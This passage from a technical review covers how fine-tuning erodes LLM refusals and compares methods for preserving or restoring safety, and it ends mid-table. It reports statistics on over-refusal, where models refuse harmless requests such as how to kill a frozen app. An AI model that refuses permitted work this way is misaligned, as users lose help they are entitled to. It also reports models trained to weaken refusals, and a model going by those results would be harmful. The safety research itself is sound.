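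When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data (*r*) in fine-tuning on school maths, safer models generally refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest. A small number of Aegis examples greatly reduced harm, but adding more sometimes increased it again. Raising *r* past the useful point may therefore make a model both less safe and less helpful.

The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. One version of the training data contained only disguised harmful requests, and the other added an equal number of harmless requests worded like attacks. The table gives results for the larger model, with ranges covering two ways of choosing the harmful requests.

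| Measure (%) | Harmful requests only | With harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 2.1–3.1 | 5.1–7.9 |
| Refusals of harmless lookalikes | 74–84 | 30–51 |
| Refusals of plain harmless requests | 32–36 | 14–17 |

The lookalikes removed about half of the unnecessary refusals and made the model slightly less safe. It still refused one in seven plain harmless requests, which would make it a poor product. The problem should be milder in a mixture that is 90% task data, because this training data contained no ordinary tasks. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and also settled on equal numbers, with the best balance at 1,200 of each.

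Adding refusals without enough other harmless data can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. They increased the number of refusals to 1,539 but left the general examples at 200, which cut the general share from about 49% to 11%. The model then refused half of 34 harmless test requests. Raising the general examples to 1,700 lowered this to 23.5%, though the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Adding more examples of helpful answers, including to such requests, lowered it to 11.8%.

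Each of those percentages comes from one training run and a very small test. The final model did about as well on a larger test, refusing 9.2% of 184 harmless requests and 97.2% of 218 harmful ones.

For a business fine-tuning a model, the best examples of harmless questions that sound harmful are probably ones its customers ask. A phone repair shop could include how to kill a frozen app and how to wipe a phone before selling it. Both sound alarming out of context, and a model that refused to answer them would annoy the people it is meant to help.

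### When the task data grows

Suppose the shop has 9,000 task examples and 1,000 safety examples, and its task data then grows tenfold. It could keep the share of safety examples fixed or keep their number fixed:

| | Task examples | Safety examples | *r* | λ | Safety examples per batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| Fixed share | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
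| Fixed count | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.18 |

When safety examples make up a fixed share of the training data, nearly every training step includes an example of refusing. If their number is fixed instead, one appears about every six steps, which leaves more steps in between for the task data to change the model.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of two instruction-tuned models on a mix of safety and general data. They kept the number of safety examples fixed at 4,000 while increasing the general examples from 4,000 to 20,000, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. As the share fell, the models gained less safety but also lost less of their general ability.

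Mou and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to requests from WildJailbreak. The rate was 18.3% before training, 0.05% after training on 4,000 safety examples alone, and 15.3% after training on those examples plus 12,000 general ones. The 0.05% rate overstates the benefit of training on safety examples alone, because the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test also fell from 54% to 9% and models trained this way often refused harmless requests. On two other safety test sets, the mixture still cut the rate to about 3%, so the extra general data mainly weakened the model's resistance to the hardest requests.

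Menezes and colleagues also kept the number of safety examples constant, at 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, while they raised the share of general data from 10% to 60%. The general data therefore grew from about 200 examples to about 2,700. The models refused all 16 harmful test requests when the general share was 30% or less, and 14 or 15 of them at higher shares, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Refusals still made up a third of the largest mixture, a much higher share than most customisers would use.

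Both experiments tested adding safety to a model rather than preserving it during a customer's task. Fang and colleagues used a fixed share of r = 0.1 on every task, and Zhang and colleagues used one safety example per 100. Neither team tested whether the same share kept working as the data for a single task increased. None of these studies compares the two rules as one task dataset grows tenfold.

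A fixed share of safety examples is the more cautious default, since Mou and colleagues found that a fixed number has less effect as the other data grows. The theoretical bound also supports a fixed share, because its 1/λ term stays at 9 with a fixed share but rises to 90 with a fixed count. The share doesn't have to be 10%, however. Zhang and colleagues got large improvements from about 100 well-chosen refusals at a share of 1%, while Fang and colleagues' BeaverTails mixtures did harm at 10%.

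Ten thousand good safety examples may be hard to find. The shop could instead repeat its 1,000 examples ten times, or multiply their weight in the loss by ten. Either would restore λ to 0.11. In their medical work, Shi and colleagues use one set of weights to select examples and a separate setting to control how strongly the safety-oriented data influences the final training. If the shop repeats its examples, though, the model may memorise the 1,000 requests without learning to refuse others.

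A developer can find out how many safety examples its own model needs by fine-tuning on the larger dataset with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 of them, using several random seeds for each. It should test each version for harmful responses, over-refusal and task performance, then choose the smallest number that meets its limits on all three. If the model is no safer with 10,000 examples than with 3,000, the money would be better spent on finding requests that it still answers unsafely.

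## Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model

Besides adding safety examples to the training data, a customiser can limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, which researchers call regularisation. The easiest methods only adjust the settings of an ordinary fine-tuning run. Others add a penalty to the loss, check each training step against a set of safety examples, or replace supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

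### Gentler settings

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with many combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The best settings cut the harmful-response rate from 16.0% in an ordinary run to 4.6%. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10, rose from 4.5 to 4.9 on Dolly and fell from 5.0 to 4.7 on Alpaca.

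Small learning rates and large batches worked best. A customiser whose hardware can't hold a large batch can use gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before changing the weights. With 8,000 examples and a batch size of 8, an epoch normally takes 1,000 steps. Accumulating over ten batches cuts this to 100 steps, each based on 80 examples. Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs to make up for the slower learning. With extra epochs, the harmful-response rate stayed high at a high learning rate but fell from 15.6% to 8.6% at a lower one.

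Two other common choices also helped on Dolly. Training with LoRA instead of changing all the weights gave a rate of 3.7%, and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, gave 9.6%.

These results probably overstate what a customiser would gain. The 4.6% comes from the best of many runs, and the main test looked for refusal phrases, which is an unreliable way to judge answers. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the tuned settings lowered the rate only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model's score on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also fell, from 80.5% to 74.8%.

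A low learning rate can also stop the model from learning the task. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001 in supervised fine-tuning. The lower rate caused less forgetting, but the models did not reach the same task performance even when trained for ten epochs instead of two. Kim and colleagues may have missed this problem because they measured general conversation, a skill their models already had. A company teaching a model something new should compare settings at the same task score.

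Early stopping, which ends a run when the score on held-out task examples stops improving, is of limited use for preserving safety. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage to safety came in the first ten steps. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm often peaked in the first or second epoch and then fell, so a short run could end when harm was highest. It is better to save several copies of the model during training, discard those below a minimum task score, and keep the safest of the rest.

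Learning-rate warm-up is worth adding to any of these runs because it requires no extra compute and prevented nearly all of the damage to Llama-2's safety training when the model was fine-tuned on two harmless datasets.

### Averaging the weights

By averaging the weights over training steps, Kim and colleagues got lower rates than with the best settings: 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca. With θₜ for the weights at step *t* and η for the share kept from the previous average, the printed rule is

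$$\theta_{\text{avg},t}=\eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Raising η to 0.4 cut the rate on Dolly to zero, but the conversation score fell from 4.5 to 3.3. With η at 0.01, the rate was 10.2%.

The printed rule can't explain these results. At η = 0.25, the setting listed for the 2.7% result, the current weights make up 75% of the average and the previous step's weights another 19%. After ten steps, the starting model's share is less than one millionth, so the average is almost the same as the ordinary fine-tuned model and should be about as harmful. The paper describes the method as a way to hold on to the original weights, so the code may mix those weights back in at every step. Anyone trying to reproduce the result should check the code first.

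Slower averages keep more of the early weights. In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) explain that averaging smooths out the noise of small batches but makes the model lag behind ordinary training. Their version of averaging corrects the lag and learns faster, but it may be worse for safety because the correction removes the pull towards older weights.

### Penalising changes in the answers

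The simplest penalty is proportional to the squared size of the change in the weights. It did little to reduce harmful responses, even though Kim and colleagues found that models further from their starting weights tended to be more harmful. On Dolly the penalty cut the harmful-response rate from 16.0% to 14.4%, and on Alpaca it made no difference, while conversation scores fell on both.

One reason may be that the direction in which the weights change matters more than the size of the change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked weights during benign fine-tuning and found that safety fell as the weights drifted towards the "danger directions" that harmful training produces. A penalty on all change restricts useful learning just as much as it restricts this drift.

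KL regularisation penalises changes in the model's answers instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the phone repair shop's model has only two possible answers to a customer with a cracked screen: "Form B7", which the shop wants, and some general advice. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If *p* is the new probability of "Form B7", the loss on this prompt is

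$$-\ln p+\lambda\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.2}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.8}\right]$$

The first term falls as *p* rises towards 1, and the part in brackets grows as *p* moves away from 0.2. The table shows the value of *p* that gives the lowest total for each λ.

| λ | Probability of "Form B7" | Task loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
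| 10 | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.01 |

With λ at 10, the model changes and learns very little. With λ at 0.1 (not shown), *p* would be 0.9998, so the penalty would have almost no effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues used an even smaller λ, 0.001, in their six-objective comparison.

The penalty requires also running each batch through the starting model. With LoRA, the customiser can do this by switching off the adapter, without holding a second copy of the model in memory.

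A more serious problem is that developers normally compute the penalty on the task prompts, which here are all about phones. Like the task loss, a penalty computed this way can be the same for a model that still refuses harmful requests and one that no longer does. It can protect refusals indirectly by preserving the model's general behaviour, but a customiser who wants direct protection has to compute it on harmful prompts too. This requires only the prompts, because the starting model supplies the probabilities.

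Some evidence suggests that limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model may protect safety training indirectly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science or tool use and measured how much it forgot on six general tests. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image-recognition network. The size of the weight change did not consistently predict forgetting. But none of the six tests measured refusals, and Kalajdzievski's experiment showed that refusals and other skills can decline at different rates.

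### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method from continual learning. It penalises changes to each weight according to how much the earlier skill depends on it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

F_i is the sensitivity of weight i, taken from the Fisher information matrix. The customiser estimates it from safety examples before training. Changing a sensitive weight adds a large penalty to the training loss, so the model learns the task mainly by changing weights that have little effect on refusals.

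EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it can greatly underestimate the damage from changing two weights together. It can also do little to preserve refusals without hindering learning of the task if both depend on the same weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues' results imply they often do.

### Restricting the first words

If safety training mainly affects how an answer begins, a customiser can restrict changes there and leave the rest of the answer free. Qi and colleagues' first-token limit does this with a different loss for each token:

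$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is always between 0 and 1, and β_t sets how tightly the loss restricts token *t*. Training starts at normal speed. As the target token becomes more likely than it was under the starting model, its influence on training shrinks, and a larger β_t makes it shrink sooner.

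Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose training has made a target token 100 times more likely, raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.1. The token then has 18% of its normal influence if it comes first in the answer, 0.02% if it is second to fifth, and 77% if it comes later.

On harmless data, the limit added little to the protection that warm-up gave alone, and it reduced performance on some tasks more than others. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, using warm-up and the limit together lowered Llama-2's summarising score from 51.7 to 50.1 and its score on database queries from 99.1 to 98.5, but its accuracy on school maths fell further, from 41.7% to 37.4%. It therefore makes sense to try warm-up before adding the limit.

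The method suits long answers better than short ones. "Form B7" is only three tokens long, so the restriction would apply to everything the shop wants the model to learn. The same is true of most classification and multiple-choice tasks.

### Continual learning methods compared

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety training as the first task in a sequence and fine-tuning on the customer's data as the second, so they could test existing methods for reducing forgetting. They gave the pretrained Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school maths, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or writing Python code.

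EWC was one of six methods. Two others work as follows:

- Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last internal activations on the task prompts. It needs no safety examples.
- Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety examples with the starting model's raw scores for every possible next token, known as logits. During training, it penalises changes in those scores.

With *h* for the activations, *f* for the logits, *z* for the stored logits and B for the stored safety examples, their penalties are

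$$\text{LwF: }\ \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2\qquad\text{DER: }\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them to correct the training steps. If a step on the task would raise the loss on the safety examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{task}}\leftarrow g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}\qquad\text{if } g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}<0$$

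For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 2), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). Fine-tuning still updates the first weight but leaves the second unchanged.

The remaining methods are Refresh, which replays safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step to each batch, and MagMax, which merges models after training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three test sets, and the task score. All of the fine-tuning data was harmless.

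| Method | Maths: harmful | Maths: score | Reviews: harmful | Reviews: score | Code: harmful | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
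| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

The methods that store safety examples, DER, Refresh and A-GEM, clearly did best, keeping the rate below 2% on every task. EWC did badly on maths and reduced the model's coding score by more than half. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to EWC's known difficulty in balancing old and new skills.

LwF did surprisingly well for a method that uses only task prompts, which suggests that the indirect protection described above can be strong in practice. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also restricts changes to the model's internal activations, but only in the components linked to refusing, and leaves the others free to change for the task.

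The size of the improvements depends on an unusually fragile starting model. Ordinary training on school maths raised the rate to 66.0% here, whereas Meta's Llama-2 chat model reached only 3.3% after training on the same kind of data in Qi and colleagues' tests. The judges and test sets differed, but a gap this large suggests that 10,000 supervised examples protected the model much less than Meta's training did. The methods also replayed examples from the collection used to make the model safe, which most customisers don't have.

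Much of DER's benefit probably comes from simply having safety examples. Alssum and colleagues compared DER with simple mixing when a tenth of the data was harmful, as might happen with unread customer chats, but not when all of it was harmless. After maths training, the rate was 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 5.8% with safety examples mixed in and 2.3% with DER. DER kept the rate to 3.5% even with only 50 stored examples, or 1% of the task data.

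In those runs, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. LwF may therefore be the better choice for a company that has clean data and needs to keep unnecessary refusals low. It is a poor choice for unchecked data, because its rate jumped to 55.6% when a fifth of the examples were harmful. It can also reduce task performance more on other models. On Mistral-7B, the maths score was 36.6% with LwF, 48.2% with DER and 49.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

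### Limiting how often safety examples get worse

An average penalty can hide serious failures. Suppose a customiser measures how much fine-tuning raises the loss on each of 100 refusals. If every loss rises by 0.1, each refusal is about 10% less likely than before. If 90 losses stay the same and ten rise by 1.0, the average rise is still 0.1, but those ten refusals are 63% less likely.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of safety examples that get much worse. For each harmful request *x* with safe answer *r*, the rise in loss is

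$$\Delta\ell_i=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi_\theta(r_i\mid x_i)$$

and the chance constraint on *n* examples is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i>\tau\}\le\alpha$$

The symbol **1** is 1 for each example whose loss has risen by more than τ, and 0 otherwise. With τ set to 0.1 and α to 0.05, at most 5% of the examples may have a rise in loss of more than 0.1. The first model above passes this test and the second fails it.

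A count changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so training replaces it with a ramp, the larger of 0 and 1 + 10(Δℓ − τ). The ramp is never below the count, so keeping the ramp within the limit guarantees that the count is also within it on the same examples. At each step, the method checks whether the planned update would break the limit too quickly and, if so, makes the smallest correction that restores the limit, much as A-GEM does. This takes an extra pass through the model and roughly doubles the time per step. Each check uses only a small batch of safety examples, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

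With the chosen settings, however, the ramp works much like an average. When τ is 0.1, the expression becomes 10Δℓ for any example that has got worse and 0 for any that hasn't. The constraint then requires the average rise, with improvements counted as zero, to stay below 0.005. Both models in the example would fail by a wide margin. The method still stops improvements on some examples from cancelling rises on others, but it treats one large rise the same as several small ones with the same total.

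All of the experiments included deliberately harmful training data, so they provide little evidence about ordinary customisation. The closest to ordinary use had 5% harmful examples. The table shows this experiment beside a much harsher one in which half of the examples were harmful, both on Qwen3.5-4B. The table also includes three rival methods, described below.

| Method | Reviews, 5% harmful data: harmful answers | Task score | Maths, 50% harmful data: harmful answers | Task score |
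|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0 | 94.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 98.5 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| Chance constraint | 31.1 | 96.2 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| SafeGrad | 37.7 | 97.8 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| SaLoRA | 43.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| AsFT | 37.8 | 95.3 | 34.8 | 13.8 |

The chance constraint held harm near its starting level in both cases. On film reviews it cost about 2 points of accuracy, but on maths it gave up most of what the model could have learned. (The maths scores are only a rough guide. Answers had a limit of 256 tokens, which may have cut off some correct solutions.)

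A constraint can preserve only what the model learns from the safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab took their safety examples from the "safe" answers in BeaverTails, the dataset that made several models less safe in the mixing experiments. Preliminary safety training on these answers lowered Qwen3.5-4B's harmful-response rate from 43.0% to 35.0%, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's from 43.4% to 54.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 55.3% to 78.6%. Holding the latter two models at these higher rates would leave a customer worse off than starting from the developer's original release.

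### Avoiding safety-related directions

Checking every training step against safety examples takes a lot of computation, so some methods choose which directions to protect before training begins. SaLoRA uses a set of safety examples to find a direction linked to safety, then removes that direction from every fine-tuning gradient. *AsFT* needs no safety data. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the safety-trained version and calls the difference the "alignment direction". In its experiments, moving the weights along this direction left safety intact, while moving them at right angles to it quickly damaged safety.

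AsFT therefore penalises the part of the LoRA update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. If an update of length 5 has a component of 3 along the alignment direction and 4 perpendicular to it, the penalty applies only to the 4. But a large model has a huge number of directions perpendicular to any given one, and most of the changes it needs for a new task probably lie among them. This may be why AsFT kept harm low in the maths test but left the model worse at maths than before. AsFT also requires the weights from before safety training, which not every developer releases.

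SaLoRA did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in either test. This fits the finding in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that, during benign fine-tuning, movement along the safety directions stayed about the same while drift towards the danger directions grew. Blocking movement along a safety direction would not stop that drift.

Fixed directions have a more general weakness. The directions that matter for safety may change during training, so those calculated from the starting model could become misleading. Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models still lost safety when small sets of safety-related weights were frozen during fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts safe behaviour to less influential parts of the weights, and the theory of curved training paths predicts that an update which begins outside the sensitive directions can bend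 into them.

SafeGrad avoids this by recalculating the conflict at every step. It compares the task gradient with the gradient of a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its safety-trained version, and removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the penalty's gradient. In the harsh maths test, it cut harm by 14 points and accuracy by 9, a more balanced result than AsFT's. Customisers could also recalculate SaLoRA's direction every few hundred steps, which would take less compute than doing so at every step.

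### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else chose. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes several answers to each prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model therefore learns only from answers it could already give. Training on such answers, which researchers call on-policy data, seems to cause much less forgetting.

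Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to follow precise instructions, answer general knowledge questions and solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested for forgetting on benchmarks that included two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Reinforcement learning usually improved task performance at least as much as supervised training did, and it caused little forgetting, while supervised training caused a lot. But the main comparison averages the safety scores with scores for other skills, so it doesn't show how much safety each method preserved.

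Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain the difference in forgetting between supervised training and reinforcement learning. They represent the model's answers as two bell curves, one for its old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training stretched the model's answers to cover the new target and took probability from the old curve, which lost 12% of its overlap with the original. Reinforcement learning mostly moved the new curve to the target and left the old one alone. With only one bell curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training (70% against 64%), so the explanation depends on the model already having separate kinds of answers.

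The KL penalty in the usual reinforcement learning objective does not seem to be the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. Removing the penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' tests, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the same advantage without using one. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image-recognition experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the training answers were chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model. This suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the training algorithm.

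Cho, Song and colleagues make the most direct safety comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 harmful requests from five collections. Supervised fine-tuning raised the harmful-response rate by an average of 24.8 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2. They conclude that reinforcement learning avoids the trade-off between safety and capability.

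Their detailed results are less encouraging. These figures are for the only starting model they compared under both methods. Harmful answers were counted on the largest collection, 1,000 requests from BeaverTails. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Harmful answers (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 16.7 |
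| Supervised, OpenThinker | 27.5 | 60.0 |
| Supervised, s1.1 | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Reinforcement learning increased harm here by about 6 points, even though the model learned very little from it. The two supervised models learned far more, from much harder material. Because the training data and the amount of learning both differed, the comparison can't show which method does less damage for the same improvement.

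The average fall of 3.2 points is also misleading. On the BeaverTails requests, only the two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B became safer after reinforcement learning, and that base model gave harmful answers 62.6% of the time before that training. The rate of harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points in the other four models. Those four are the better guide for a customiser starting from a model with good safeguards.

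Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that safety need not change. If *g* is the chance that a type of answer *r* earns the reward, the ideal result of training is

$$p^{*}(r\mid x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g(r)}{\beta}\right)$$

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. On a harmful request that has nothing to do with the task, no answer earns a reward, so the probabilities stay as they were. But this assumes that training can change the model's answers to maths questions without affecting its answers to anything else. An ideal supervised run could do that too. Real models lose safety because the same weights handle both, and the proof leaves this out.

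When safety and reward are related, the KL penalty is supposed to limit the change. Cho and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model. This is too small to impose a limit in practice, because it lets the ideal solution favour an answer that always succeeds over one that never does by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰.

Customisers can get some of the advantage of reinforcement learning without using it. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch, kept the correct ones and used them for supervised training. This greatly reduced forgetting, whereas using only answers from the starting model was not enough. The procedure requires checking answers reliably, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for legal advice.

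Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. If the phone repair shop's model has no knowledge of Form B7, it will never write that name, and there will be nothing to reward. The shop could list the forms in the system prompt and train the model to choose between them. If the shop wants the model to memorise the forms, it will first need at least a short supervised run, which carries the same risk to the safeguards as any other supervised run.

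## Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A company may discover that its model has become less safe only after it has spent the training budget. Or it may have downloaded a model that someone else fine-tuned and not have the training data. It can still edit the weights, which can take only seconds, or leave them unchanged and add protection while the model is running. Fine-tuning seems to displace safe behaviour without fully erasing it, so a small correction may restore many refusals.

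### Adding back a safety direction

Two models with the same architecture have matching lists of weights, so a customiser can subtract one from the other. Adding the difference to a third model tends to transfer whatever distinguishes the first two, a technique known as task arithmetic. To restore safety, the customiser subtracts a less safe version of the model from a safer one and adds a fraction γ of the difference:

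$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\gamma\left(\theta_{\text{safer}}-\theta_{\text{less safe}}\right)$$

If a weight is 0.50 in the safer version, 0.40 in the less safe one and 0.43 in the fine-tuned model, a γ of 0.5 raises the fine-tuned weight to 0.48.

RESTA, introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024), takes the difference in weights between the safety-trained model and a copy that has lost its safeguards but can still follow instructions. If the pretrained version were used instead of this copy, the difference would also include what the developer taught the model about being helpful.

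RESTA assumes that fine-tuning moves the model some distance λ backwards along the safety direction. A repair of strength γ = 0.5 falls 0.3 short if λ is 0.8 and overshoots by 0.3 if λ is 0.2. Nobody can measure λ directly in a real model, so the customiser has to find a good γ by testing.

Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 throughout. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets and tested it on 196 harmful questions from a collection not used to build the safety direction. RESTA cut the average rate of harmful responses, which they call the "unsafety score", from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA training and from 10.6% to 1.5% after training all the weights. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate was also 1.5%. No task score fell by more than 1.3 points.

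### Repairing chosen layers

RESTA changes the whole model, including layers that fine-tuning may not have harmed. SafeLoRA (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) tests each layer of a LoRA adapter and changes only those that fail. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same test but repairs the failing layers differently.

For each layer, the test subtracts the pretrained weights from the safety-trained ones to get V. It then compares the fine-tuning update, ΔW, with a version of it projected onto the directions in V:

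$$C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F},\qquad \rho=\cos\left(\Delta W,\;C\,\Delta W\right)$$

A low ρ means that the update mostly points away from the directions in which the developer's own training moved the model. If ρ is below a threshold τ, SafeLoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. SafeMERGE mixes it with the matching layer of a second adapter, ΔW_s, trained on safety examples:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\Delta W+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

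Take an update of (3, 4) where V contains only the first direction and has length 1. The projection is (3, 0) and ρ is 0.6, so the layer fails a threshold of 0.7. SafeLoRA keeps (3, 0) and discards the rest, which may include much of what the model learned. If the safety adapter's update is (5, 0) and α is 0.7, SafeMERGE produces (3.6, 2.8), which keeps most of the second component. (The printed formula for C also shrinks the projection when V is small. This does not affect ρ, but anyone implementing SafeLoRA should check how the code scales the result.)

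Djuhera and colleagues compared the repairs on models fine-tuned on school maths. The table gives the maths score and the percentage of answers on the DirectHarm set that Llama Guard judged harmful.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Maths | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3 | 73.8 | 14.2 | 54.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 28.3 | 78.2 | 22.1 | 77.0 |
| RESTA | 11.9 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 56.3 |
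| All layers merged with starting model | 13.5 | 77.1 | 17.7 | 65.7 |
| SafeLoRA | 15.1 | 77.9 | 19.4 | 78.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 8.8 | 78.5 | 10.1 | 78.4 |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 12.5 | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 |

RESTA erased nearly everything Qwen had learned about maths, a far greater loss than in its original tests. SafeMERGE did best on both measures and left the models safer than before fine-tuning. It can do this because the second adapter adds new safety training, for which Djuhera and colleagues used Bianchi and colleagues' public examples. The customiser has to train this adapter once and can then reuse it for other tasks.

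The direction of an update matters much more than its size when repairing a model. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by the size of their updates, Llama's maths score fell to 42.1% and its harmful-response rate was still 17.4%.

SafeMERGE's main weakness is over-refusal, which the original comparison did not measure. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied SafeMERGE to five fine-tuned models and sent each one 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The share that the models wrongly refused rose by 11 to 19 percentage points, which is probably too much for a customer service assistant.

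### A clinical assistant

*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library that runs many repair methods and scores them with the same tests. In one case study, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors reduced the share of HarmBench requests that the model refused from 87.0% to 57.5%, and the model began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. Its accuracy on medical exam questions barely changed, so a company that tracked only medical skill would not have noticed the drop in safety.

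They then tried three repairs and adjusted the strength of each separately. AdvBench is another set of harmful requests. Higher is better in all three percentage columns.

| Version | Strength | HarmBench refusals (%) | AdvBench refusals (%) | Medical accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
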